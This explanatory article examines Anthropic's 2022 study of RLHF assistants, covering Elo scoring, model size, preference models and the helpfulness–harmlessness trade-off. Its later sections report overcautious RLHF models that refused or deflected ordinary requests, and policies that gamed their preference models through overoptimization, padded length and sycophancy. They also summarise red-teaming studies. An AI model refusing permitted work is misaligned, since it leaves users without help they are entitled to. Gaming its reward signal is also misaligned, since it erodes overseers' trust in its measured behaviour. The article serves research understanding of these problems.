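# Human-judged Elo scores and model size in Anthropic's 2022 study of RLHF assistants

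## How were crowdworkers' choices turned into a score?

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues, published by the AI company Anthropic in April 2022, studies chat assistants trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then trains to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Anthropic trained assistants of seven sizes this way and asked paid crowdworkers which ones they preferred. The paper's first figure plots each assistant's Elo score, on the scale used for chess ratings, against its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Some of the assistants learned from comparisons about helpfulness alone (the helpful-only models), and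 others from comparisons about both helpfulness and harmlessness (the HH models).

### The training sequence

Each assistant began as an ordinary language model that predicts the next piece of text. The model designs came from Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell, Bai and colleagues. The seven sizes are 13M, 42M, 197M, 810M, 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters, each roughly four times the one before. In the 2021 work, every size trained on the same 400 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). This text was mostly web pages and books, with about a tenth of it Python code.

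The next step was context distillation. Askell and colleagues had found that a long prompt, fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, was enough to make a plain language model behave like one. But a prompt of 4,600 words takes up room and computing time in every conversation. Context distillation trains the effect of the prompt into the model itself. The researchers put the prompt *C* in front of ordinary text *X*, recorded the probabilities that the 52B model gave to each next token, and then finetuned a model to give the same probabilities without the prompt. The quantity to minimise is

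$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X|C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where the KL divergence on the right measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Models of every size learned from the 52B model's recorded predictions. The resulting context-distilled models were the starting point for RLHF, and the 52B one is the baseline in the Elo figure.

The preference model (PM) also started as a language model. It first trained on public signs of approval, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia, and then on the crowdworkers' own comparisons. It reads a conversation and outputs one number *r* for the final reply. For each pair of replies the training loss is

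$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

which shrinks as the reply that people chose pulls ahead of the other.

In the final stage, RLHF proper, the policy (the assistant being trained) started as a copy of the context-distilled model. It generated one reply to each prompt and received the reply's PM score as its reward. About 137,000 of the prompts came from the crowdworkers' conversations, and a large language model generated another 369,000. The reward also included a penalty of 0.001 times the KL divergence from the starting model. That divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was less than a tenth of a PM point, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.

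### The comparison test

To compare two finished models, a crowdworker chatted with both at once. The worker wrote a message, each model replied, and the worker picked the better reply before the conversation continued from there. Each pick counted as a win for the model that wrote the reply, so one conversation could produce several wins. In the 2021 version of the test, Askell and colleagues got three to five wins from each conversation. They also randomised which model was labelled "A" or "B", and slowed the faster model to match the other so that workers could not guess which was which. They warned that a weak model may do badly early in a conversation and so change what the worker can ask later.

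Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply, and Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons where a worker was unsure. Discarding them widens the Elo gaps between models. Suppose workers pick model A 40 times in 100 comparisons, pick model B 20 times and are unsure 40 times. Without the unsure cases, A wins 67% of the time, which is a lead of about 120 Elo points. If each unsure case counted as half a win for each model, A would win 60% of the time, a lead of about 70 points.

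Workers judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate sessions, and each had its own score. In the helpfulness sessions, workers asked for help with any task that could be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness sessions, known as red-teaming, they tried to draw out bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Higher is better on both scales in the figure, so being chosen in a red-teaming session presumably lowers a model's harmlessness score. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

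### From wins to Elo points

An Elo rating turns a difference between two players into a probability that one beats the other. If models A and B have ratings $E_A$ and $E_B$, the predicted share of comparisons that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

The formula printed in the paper has only "Δ(Elo Score)" in the exponent. It is correct if Δ means the other model's rating minus this model's rating. If the subtraction were reversed, the formula would give the higher-rated model the lower chance of winning.

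Bai and colleagues fitted the ratings by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the set of ratings that makes the observed wins as probable as possible. For a pair of models with win counts $N_A$ and $N_B$, the log-likelihood is

$$N_A \log P(A \text{ beats } B) + N_B \log P(B \text{ beats } A)$$

With only two models, the rating gap is $400 \log_{10}(N_A/N_B)$, where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the number of wins for each model, so 64 wins against 36 gives a gap of about 100 points. With more models, the fit finds a set of ratings that matches the results of all the pairings as closely as possible. Adding the same amount to every rating changes no prediction, so only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and the figure needs a baseline.

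Anthropic's scores come from a maximum-likelihood fit over all comparisons at once, known as the Bradley–Terry model, and are plotted in Elo units. The order of the comparisons has no effect on this fit. Chess ratings, by contrast, are updated after each game. Sequential updates give recent games more weight, so the ranking depends on the order of play, as *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) points out. *MedArena* (2026), a comparison of language models by clinicians, reports ratings computed both ways.

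Both the preference model (PM), which scores single replies, and the Elo fit, which scores whole models, predict a choice from the difference between two scores. One PM point equals about 174 Elo points (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10). If the Elo ratings are divided by this number, the negative logarithm of each predicted probability is the PM's training loss.

| Elo gap | PM gap | Predicted win rate of the higher-rated model |
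|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.57 | 64% |
| 174 | 1 | 73% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 348 | 2 | 88% |
| 696 | 4 | 98% |

A lead of 100 points means that workers would still choose the lower-rated model more than a third of the time.

### Who judged

Most of the judges were US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) who held its "Masters" qualification. Anthropic hired others through the freelancing site Upwork. At one stage, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues reviewed these workers' conversations and kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated messages, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They did not select anyone for accuracy. The resulting group of about 30 "select" workers, half from each platform, did the high-priority tasks. Of the 28 who answered a survey, 23 were between 25 and 44 years old and 19 were white.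 A larger MTurk group worked less regularly, mostly on red-teaming.

Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on 63% of about 320 comparisons from the test data, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with similar projects, though they suspect the sample was unlucky. The largest PM, which was trained in its final stage to predict the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The crowdworkers also didn't check facts much. Their instructions said that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

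Careless or uncertain judging pulls every win rate towards 50%, which narrows the gaps between Elo scores. If attentive judges would choose model A 80% of the time, the gap is 241 points. If a quarter of the picks are random instead, A's win rate drops to 72.5% and the gap to 168 points, even though neither model has changed. Something like this probably happened in 2021, when scores rose steadily from 197M to 13B parameters but hardly moved between 13B and 52B. Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and attributed the similar scores to the simple instructions and the workers' incentive to finish quickly.

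The pool of workers also changed during the project. Bai and colleagues expected that worker quality had improved, which they said complicated comparisons between early and late models. Experienced workers may also have gradually moved to more esoteric requests. The 2022 scores for context-distilled models are closer together than the 2021 scores for models with the full prompt. Bai and colleagues think this is mainly because they had dropped a sampling setting that cuts off unlikely words. They add that the workers were different, or had got used to better assistants. An Elo gap from this test therefore depends on the settings and the workers as well as the two models.

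### When one line of ratings misleads

Ratings on a single scale have to add up, so if A is 2 PM points above B and B is 2 above C, A must be 4 above C. In win rates, if A beats B 88% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, A must beat C 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues doubt that this holds, and would expect the true gap between A and C to be less than 4 even if both smaller gaps were measured correctly. They give this as one of several reasons why PM scores predicted larger gains during training than crowdworkers' choices showed.

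The raw win rates from 2021 allow a rough check of whether the models' scores fit on a single line. The 197M model won 13% of its comparisons against the 13B model, and the 13B model won 45% against the 52B model. On a single line, those rates imply that the 197M model would win about 11% against the 52B model, but it won 16%. The same kind of estimate works better for the 197M model against the 13B model. Win rates linking them through the 810M and 2.7B models imply 15%, close to the actual 13%. Some of the mismatch may be chance, since about 6,000 comparisons were spread over fourteen pairings. The line looks like a fair approximation, with errors that can reach several percentage points.

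Sometimes no ranking fits the judges' combined choices. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example with three judges. The first ranks three options a, b, c, the second b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. Each judge is consistent, but the group prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, each by two votes to one. A maximum-likelihood fit would give all three options the same rating and predict an even split for every pair, although each pair actually splits two to one.

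A single judge can also produce such cycles. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons, such as accuracy in one and tone in another. For AI judges of long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% to 15.3% of cases, depending on the judging model, but those figures do not carry over to people. Raw win rates avoid the problem because they do not assume that preferences fit a single ranking, but a win rate against one opponent is a poor predictor of results against another.

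### The professional writers

The Elo figure also shows a horizontal band for human writers, whose results visibly did not fit a single line. Anthropic hired professional writers on Upwork, separate from the crowdworkers, to write close to ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The researchers then removed the last assistant reply from each conversation and had two 52B models, the best HH model and the best helpful-only model, write replacements. Each model wrote 17 replies, and the researchers kept the one from each set that the HH preference model ranked in the middle. Crowdworkers then ranked the writer's reply against the two models' replies.

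Crowdworkers preferred the HH model to the writers 56% of the time (57% in the paper's summary of its results) and the helpful-only model to the writers 51% of the time. Those rates put the HH model about 42 Elo points above the writers and the helpful-only model about 7, which implies that the HH model should score about 35 points above the helpful-only model. But when crowdworkers judged the two kinds of model on helpfulness in ordinary conversations, they preferred the helpful-only one. A single Elo scale cannot fit all three gaps, although the preferences don't form a cycle, since both models beat the writers.

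Bai and colleagues attributed the mismatch to the prompts, since the writers' conversations differed from those crowdworkers usually had. Using the HH preference model to choose both models' replies may also have contributed. The researchers did not change the order of their two models, and they plotted the writers' score as a wide band.

The researchers were also cautious about the result. They thought many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions" on which a model could easily do well. One prompt asked for everything about fracking. The writer answered in two sentences, with a statistic the researchers thought arguably misleading, while the model gave a longer and more balanced overview. The researchers were confident that they could write questions on which people would win more often, and they expected their models to be much less useful in practice than a skilled human assistant.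 In another of their examples, on the origin of the word "gaol", the model's answer contains small errors that most readers would miss without a reference book, and a crowdworker who misses them may well choose the model's answer.

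## Did larger models and fresher feedback produce assistants that people preferred?

Crowdworkers judging helpfulness preferred larger assistants to smaller ones, and RLHF assistants to context-distilled ones. In Bai and colleagues' Elo figure, the context-distilled models are the baseline, and models trained by RLHF on the static data score above them. The static data are the comparisons Anthropic collected before it deployed any RLHF models to the crowdworkers. RLHF raised the scores even of models less than a fiftieth the size of the largest. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from iterated online training to both other groups. For this training, Anthropic deployed its latest RLHF models to the crowdworkers, collected new comparisons, and retrained the preference model and the policy from scratch about once a week.

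### What a step in size was worth

The 2021 test shows the effect of size alone most clearly, because none of its models had been through RLHF. Askell and colleagues report that the 810M model beat the 197M model 66% of the time (a gap of about 115 Elo points), the 2.7B model beat the 810M model 60% of the time (about 70 points), and the 13B model beat the 2.7B model 66% of the time (about 115 points). That is roughly 100 points for each fourfold increase in size. The 52B model beat the 13B model only 55% of the time, a gap of about 35 points. Askell and colleagues blamed this flattening on hurried judging.

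The 2022 curve for context-distilled models is more compressed, mainly because Bai and colleagues dropped a sampling setting that had limited models to the most likely words that together made up 95% of the probability. They found that their RLHF models gave better replies without it. RLHF narrows the range of a model's output, so RLHF models seldom pick unlikely words even without the setting. Context-distilled models lack this protection, so some of the RLHF lead in the figure may come from dropping the setting.

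Bai and colleagues describe the lead as a large effective gain in model size. The compression affects that conversion too, because a flatter size curve makes the same lead look like a larger gain. Suppose RLHF adds 200 points. If each fourfold increase in size adds 100 points, RLHF is equivalent to making the model 16 times larger. If each adds only 50 points, it is equivalent to making the model 256 times larger.

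### Why the lines are roughly parallel

The RLHF and context-distilled lines rise at about the same rate, so RLHF added a similar number of points across sizes. Bai and colleagues explain this through the KL divergence between the policy $\pi$ and the model it started from, $\pi_0$:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

To measure how much training has changed the policy, one divides the current probability of each reply it writes by that reply's probability before training, takes the logarithm, and averages over many replies. The result is zero if training has changed nothing. For much of training, the PM score rose almost linearly with the square root of this average.

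A short calculation shows why. Suppose training changes the probability of each reply from $\pi_0(y)$ by a small amount $\delta(y)$. The average reward then changes by $\sum \delta(y)\,r(y)$, which is proportional to $\delta$. The KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum \delta(y)^2/\pi_0(y)$, which is proportional to $\delta^2$, because the changes in probability must add up to zero and so the first-order term disappears. Doubling the change therefore doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the divergence. This holds only if the starting model has room to improve in reward, which it did because nobody had yet optimised it for reward.

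When Bai and colleagues trained and scored policies of every size with the same preference models (PMs), the lines plotting PM score against distance from the starting point had roughly the same slope. If policies of different sizes also move about the same distance, RLHF adds about the same number of PM points to each, shifting the context-distilled curve upwards. Developers could then estimate the result of a large model's expensive RLHF run from its starting score and a small model's training. Bai and colleagues offer this as a conjecture. They also suggest that RLHF may mostly make a model concentrate on good replies it could already produce, as rejection sampling does by generating several replies and showing the one with the highest PM score. That would explain why the size of the starting model still matters after RLHF.

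In later experiments, larger policies gained less from optimization against a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model to reduce the cost of measurement. Their 6B policy started with a higher gold score than their 1.2B policy but improved less before its score peaked. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies of 9B to 200B parameters against a fixed 32B reward model. The average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

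Both results are evidence against extending the parallel lines beyond 52B, but neither refutes the lines. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and a model with a high test score has fewer questions left to get right, whereas an Elo scale has no upper limit.

### What else changed with size

The larger models also used more training compute, because all seven sizes trained on 400 billion tokens and a larger model does more arithmetic for each token. Compute rose from $3.0\times10^{19}$ operations for the 13M model to $1.2\times10^{23}$ for the 52B model, about 4,000-fold, so the horizontal axis could just as well show compute. The smallest model trained on about 30,000 tokens per parameter and the largest on fewer than eight, so the curve cannot show how a 52B model with proportionally more text would have scored.

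Within this family, size was a good indicator of capability because the models all had the same design and training text. Developers in 2026 vary the amount and quality of training text, and the later stages of training, separately from size, so two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in capability.

The preference data also favoured the large models. Nearly all of it came from conversations with 52B models, so the preference models were trained mostly on replies of that kind. Their scores are less reliable for a 13M model's replies, which look quite different. Bai and colleagues also found small policies harder to train and stopped some runs early when they became unstable. If comparisons had been collected from models of each size, the small assistants might have scored higher, and Elo scores might have risen less steeply with model size.

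Size helped the PMs as well. For PMs trained on helpfulness data alone, Bai and colleagues fitted the accuracy at predicting crowdworkers' choices as

$$0.72 + 0.015\log(D/80{,}000) + 0.007\log(P/10^{11})$$

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of comparisons. On this fit, doubling the number of comparisons improves accuracy as much as making the PM 4.4 times larger. The fit treats every comparison as equally useful, whereas online training rests on the idea that some are worth more than others.

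### Fresh comparisons

Bai and colleagues found that their PMs became less reliable at high scores, and blamed a shortage of training data in that range. A PM trained on few excellent replies learns little about how they differ from good ones. The researchers therefore had crowdworkers compare replies written by the best current policy.

| Data | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
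|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled 52B model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Same model, usually the best of 16 replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, over about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The static data are the first two rows. RLHF tends to make a model's replies more alike, so Anthropic deployed several versions of the policy at once to keep the new comparisons varied. The final preference model (PM) gave the online replies higher scores than the earlier ones. This is weak evidence of quality, since the online models had been trained to score well on earlier versions of that PM. On the test data, the same PM correctly predicted crowdworkers' choices in 74% of the base comparisons, 70% of those from rejection sampling and 67% of the online ones, which suggests that better replies were harder to tell apart.

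The online model's higher Elo score has possible causes other than fresher feedback. Its dataset was about 20% larger than the static one. Its preference model had a context window of 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024, and its training used each sampled reply four times instead of once, which made training more stable.

The larger number of comparisons probably mattered little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models of 0.6B to 4B parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70B gold model. They used each reward model to select the best of up to 8,192 replies. The largest achievable improvement in gold score grew approximately with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where *M* is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in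 *M*. On that curve, Anthropic's 22,000 additional comparisons would bring 2% to 3% of the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. This estimate applies only loosely, at best, to Anthropic's study, because Aouad and colleagues used no human judges and trained no policies. It also covers only the number of comparisons, not their freshness, because they collected all of theirs from one unchanging model.

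In a controlled test, Bai and colleagues trained two 52B models for helpfulness with the same settings and amount of data. One used the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other used a mix of about 15,000 comparisons each from the base, rejection-sampling and online data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the source of the comparisons matters, but it doesn't show that the online data alone caused the gain. Two-thirds of the base comparisons were replaced, and half of the replacements came from rejection sampling. A mix of only base and rejection-sampling data might have done nearly as well. The newer comparisons were also collected later in the project, when the crowdworkers had probably improved, so better judging may explain part of the gain. A third run, on an equally large mix without online data, would have separated the effect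 of rejection sampling from that of the online models.

Fresh data does not always help. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell when the researchers raised the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% and then 50%. They attribute the drop to a shortage of good prompts. They used the new data to train the policy, whereas Anthropic also used its fresh comparisons to retrain the preference model, so both results can be true.

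### Where the preference model was too optimistic

Crowdworkers' Elo scores for the online models rose during training, but by much less than the preference model predicted. That prediction was based on held-out prompts, each an existing conversation to which the policy added one reply. In the crowdworkers' test, the competing models wrote every assistant turn. When Bai and colleagues applied the preference model to the conversations from that test, its predicted gains shrank considerably, so a large part of the error came from the change in the kind of conversation.

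They next counted the reply with the higher PM score in each pair as the winner and fitted new Elo scores to these results, ignoring the size of the score difference. This made little difference to the gap. The rest of the gap arose because later versions of the policy won more often by PM score than by crowdworkers' choices on the same replies.

A separate experiment shows how such a bias can develop. Bai and colleagues split the static comparisons in half and trained a PM on each half. They then trained policies against one PM and used the other as a check. Their scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the PM used for training gave higher scores. The policy had learned to exploit peculiarities of the first PM that the second did not share. The check would have missed any mistakes common to both PMs, so the true divergence may have begun earlier.

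Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization and measured its course. Their gold model, with 6B parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. Smaller reward models, the "proxies", learned from those labels, and policies then trained against the proxies. With $d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ how fast they fade. The gold score peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then declines, while the proxy's own score keeps rising in an approximately straight line. The straight lines in Anthropic's study are also lines of PM score. They are no assurance that people's preferences kept pace.

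Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their policies could train for longer and reached a higher peak. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that larger PMs are harder to exploit. Hou and colleagues saw a similar benefit on reasoning tasks when they moved from a 9B to a 32B reward model, but the smaller model gave better results on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality. They suspect the larger one had learned the noise in the human preference data.

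The same formula yields a prediction for repeated rounds of feedback. Suppose training covers the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Gao and colleagues add up the rounds and get

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The gain from fresh feedback is $\beta d\log k$, which is greatest where overoptimization is worst. Taken literally, the formula also makes the peak *k* times as high, which cannot hold for large *k*, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They assumed each round continues from the previous policy, whereas Anthropic retrained from scratch every time. The formula supports the reasoning behind online training, but it does not give the size of the gain over Anthropic's five weeks.

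Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the same formula to methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons. The formula fitted the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### When the preferred reply is the worse one

In the gold-model experiments, the gold model's scores are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that real labels can also differ from what people want, and that their study does not address this problem. They cite an earlier experiment in which human evaluators rewarded a robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. More comparisons from the same evaluators would not have corrected this mistake.

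Anthropic's crowdworkers often made the mistake of choosing replies with dead web links, and the preference models (PMs) learned from their choices. In one test, Anthropic's researchers wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. The first admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The second was long and fluent, claimed to draw on a government website, and said there were 270 electors, with 250 needed to win, when the real figures are 538 and 270. The PMs strongly favoured the second answer.

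The 52B preference model (PM) chose the better answer in 86% of these researcher-written comparisons. In its three most confident errors, it scored a polished but misleading reply above an honest admission of ignorance. The PMs had trained only on replies written by models, so these examples were unfamiliar, and such large errors may be rarer in ordinary use.

A reply can also win comparisons by being longer without being better. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, smaller models exaggerated length more than larger ones, and correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimization. Larger models may therefore be less prone to padding their replies.

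Larger size does not protect a model against mistakes that the judges make consistently. If crowdworkers tend to choose replies that agree with them, a more capable model can raise its Elo score by learning to agree more convincingly, a habit called sycophancy. Bai and colleagues warn that human feedback stops penalising errors too subtle for the judges to notice. Better models are likely to make subtler errors, so crowdworkers' choices are least able to separate correct answers from plausible but wrong ones when the models are largest.

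## Does making an assistant harmless make it less helpful, and does scale reduce the conflict?

In the harmlessness panel of the Elo figure, the HH models score higher than the helpful-only models, which Bai and colleagues found far easier to red-team. The helpful-only models score higher on helpfulness.

Some of this conflict is unavoidable, because an assistant that helps with every request will also help someone plan a bank robbery. Refusing every request would make it harmless but useless. The loss of helpfulness on ordinary requests is more interesting, because refusing those protects nobody. The helpfulness panel comes closer to measuring that loss, since workers in those sessions were not trying to provoke the model.

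### Preference models of different sizes

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict in preference models (PMs). They trained PMs on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons, going from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, and tested every PM on both kinds of comparison. A PM trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other.

A score below chance means that the PM had learned to prefer the wrong reply. The reply that does what the worker asked is usually the better one in a helpfulness session but the more harmful one in a red-teaming session. A PM trained only on helpfulness comparisons will therefore tend to favour the harmful reply in red-teaming sessions, and a PM trained only on red-teaming comparisons will tend to favour refusals of ordinary requests.

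Larger PMs learned both lessons more easily. Their average accuracy rose steeply once the mixture contained a little of each kind, then stayed nearly flat. Small PMs had a clearer peak in the middle and lost accuracy on either side of it. In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the weight $\lambda$ of the harmlessness comparisons in the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

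Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percentage points for the 13M PM, but by only 1.5 for the 52B PM. Average accuracy across helpfulness and harmlessness was higher with $\lambda$ at 2 or 3 than at 1. This is about what one would expect, since the static data contain 2.2 times as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness ones.

Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model first classifies the conversation and then applies the matching standard, helpfulness or harmlessness. Larger preference models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, so the two standards interfere less.

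These experiments show that scale eases the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in preference models, but they don't show this for the trained assistants. Bai and colleagues also limit their claim to preference models, and they still expect caution to reduce performance somewhat.

### Red-teaming at three sizes

At Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to draw harmful replies from models of 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters. They compared a plain language model, one with the long prompt of example dialogues, one with rejection sampling, and one trained by RLHF. A preference model scored every reply for harmlessness, and the researchers kept the worst score from each conversation. By this measure, the RLHF models became harder to red-team as they grew, while the other three types showed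 a flat trend.

So size alone did not make a model safer, but it seems to have made RLHF more effective. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because each RLHF model trained against a PM of its own size, so a larger policy also had a better PM. Training also aimed to raise the kind of score that the researchers then measured. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size, but those ratings are noisy. When three reviewers read a sample of the conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original worker was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

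Ganguli and colleagues found that models using rejection sampling were the hardest to red-team overall. They thought these models tended to be harmless by being evasive, declining or deflecting requests without engaging with them or explaining why. The study did not measure helpfulness, so it can't show whether these models were also less helpful.

### Why refusal was easy to learn

Anthropic's RLHF models had the same problem. Earlier in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. They recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

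To diagnose this, Bai and colleagues compared a policy's PM scores with the scores of the replies in the comparison data. The policy scored near the top of the range on red-teaming prompts, but in the ordinary range on helpfulness prompts, where it could still improve. Training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. Bai and colleagues think harmlessness is easier to learn, because a model only has to recognise a harmful request and reply "I can't answer that" to score very well on a red-teaming prompt.

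The red-teaming instructions made the conflict worse. Anthropic had workers choose the more harmful reply to explore the models' weaknesses fully, so red-teaming conversations got worse from turn to turn, while helpfulness conversations got better. After the first turn, the data never showed what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request would look like. The preference models learned what to avoid, and a flat refusal avoided all of it. Collecting more comparisons in the same way would not have fixed this. Online training didn't fix it either, because Anthropic collected no harmlessness comparisons at that stage.

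Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. They planned to train one by having workers choose the best reply instead of the worst. They had tried something similar early on, but some workers found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour while rewarding good behaviour, and made mistakes.

In the meantime, the researchers used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF, which they describe as a partial solution. This shifts the balance toward helpfulness but doesn't teach the model a better way to refuse. By adjusting the balance, they could produce models that avoided sensitive topics almost entirely or models that nearly always engaged with them. The gap between the HH and helpful-only models in the Elo figure therefore depends partly on the balance they chose.

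### The same comparison with new instructions

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) compared helpful-only and HH models again, along with some new ones. Crowdworkers made 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons. This time they were also told that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the request and explained the objection.

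The harmlessness gap between the helpful-only and HH models was much smaller than in April. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues believe that the instruction lowered the scores of the evasive HH models and raised those of the helpful-only models. But the judges also now came from the data company Surge AI instead of MTurk and Upwork, the underlying language models had improved, and RLHF started from plain language models instead of context-distilled ones.

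Another result from the same work supports their explanation. The HH model's harmlessness Elo score fell late in training, but over the same training its replies to 64 red-teaming prompts became less harmful according to an automatic rating from 0 to 4. Growing evasiveness would explain both trends, because the model would produce less harm but also fewer replies that the workers liked. The automatic rating has its own weakness, since it came from a model trained to predict how successful red-teamers thought they had been, and different workers may grade differently.

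A harmlessness Elo score therefore measures what the judges were told to reward. In April they could prefer a flat refusal for its harmlessness alone, but in December they preferred an equally harmless reply that gave reasons.

Constitutional AI is also a training method, designed partly to remove evasiveness. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, criticises the answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. A language model finetuned on the rewritten answers then produces pairs of replies, and another model judges which reply is less harmful, again using written principles. The researchers wrote 16 principles for each stage. They trained a preference model on about 183,000 of these judgments and about 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning as before.

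The resulting 52B models were less harmful than the HH models at the same level of helpfulness, and almost never evasive. The models were all the same size, so the improvement came from the training, not from scale. However, the test favoured them because it rewarded the quality the method was meant to produce.

Each round of rewriting still raised the answers' harmlessness scores and lowered their helpfulness scores. Models trained for too long became harsh towards users or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

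### Rewarding a useful refusal

OpenAI took up the same problem in 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each reply a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and multiply them to get the reward:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A seriously unsafe answer has *s* = 0, so its reward is 0 however useful it is. A flat refusal is perfectly safe but hardly helpful, so it might get 0.1. A reply that withholds the dangerous part, explains why and suggests a safe alternative might get 0.6, because *h* also includes indirect help. (The 0.1 and 0.6 are only illustrations.) Under this reward, the best response to a harmful request is close to what Anthropic had wanted from its "hostage negotiator".

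OpenAI trained one model to refuse and another to use safe completion, intending them to differ only in their safety training. The researchers ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had an AI model grade the replies. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. Among replies graded safe, it scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on malicious requests, on a four-point scale. Its gains on benign and dual-use requests were small but significant.

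The large gain on malicious requests is partly due to how responses are scored. A flat refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2, and concrete alternatives that serve the user's goal score 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two while still withholding everything dangerous the user asked for. The small gain on benign requests is better evidence that the conflict has eased, because those requests involve nothing dangerous to withhold.

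On 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour, human reviewers also found the safe-completion model more helpful than the refusal-trained model 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. Excluding ties, that is a lead of about 100 Elo points. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

Yuan and colleagues also compared two released models, GPT-5, which was trained with safe completion, and the older o3, which was trained to refuse. GPT-5 was more helpful, and it was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. They suggest that safe completion works especially well for stronger models. That may be right, but the two models differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of scale. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which presents a way to make refusals more constructive,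 describes a growing line of training research with similar aims.

### Refusals in 2026

Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, describe the conflict with two rates: how often a model responds harmlessly to harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones, known as over-refusal. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests, with over-refusal among the lowest of any recent model. The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports similar results, with very low over-refusal on questions about Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, though some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse.

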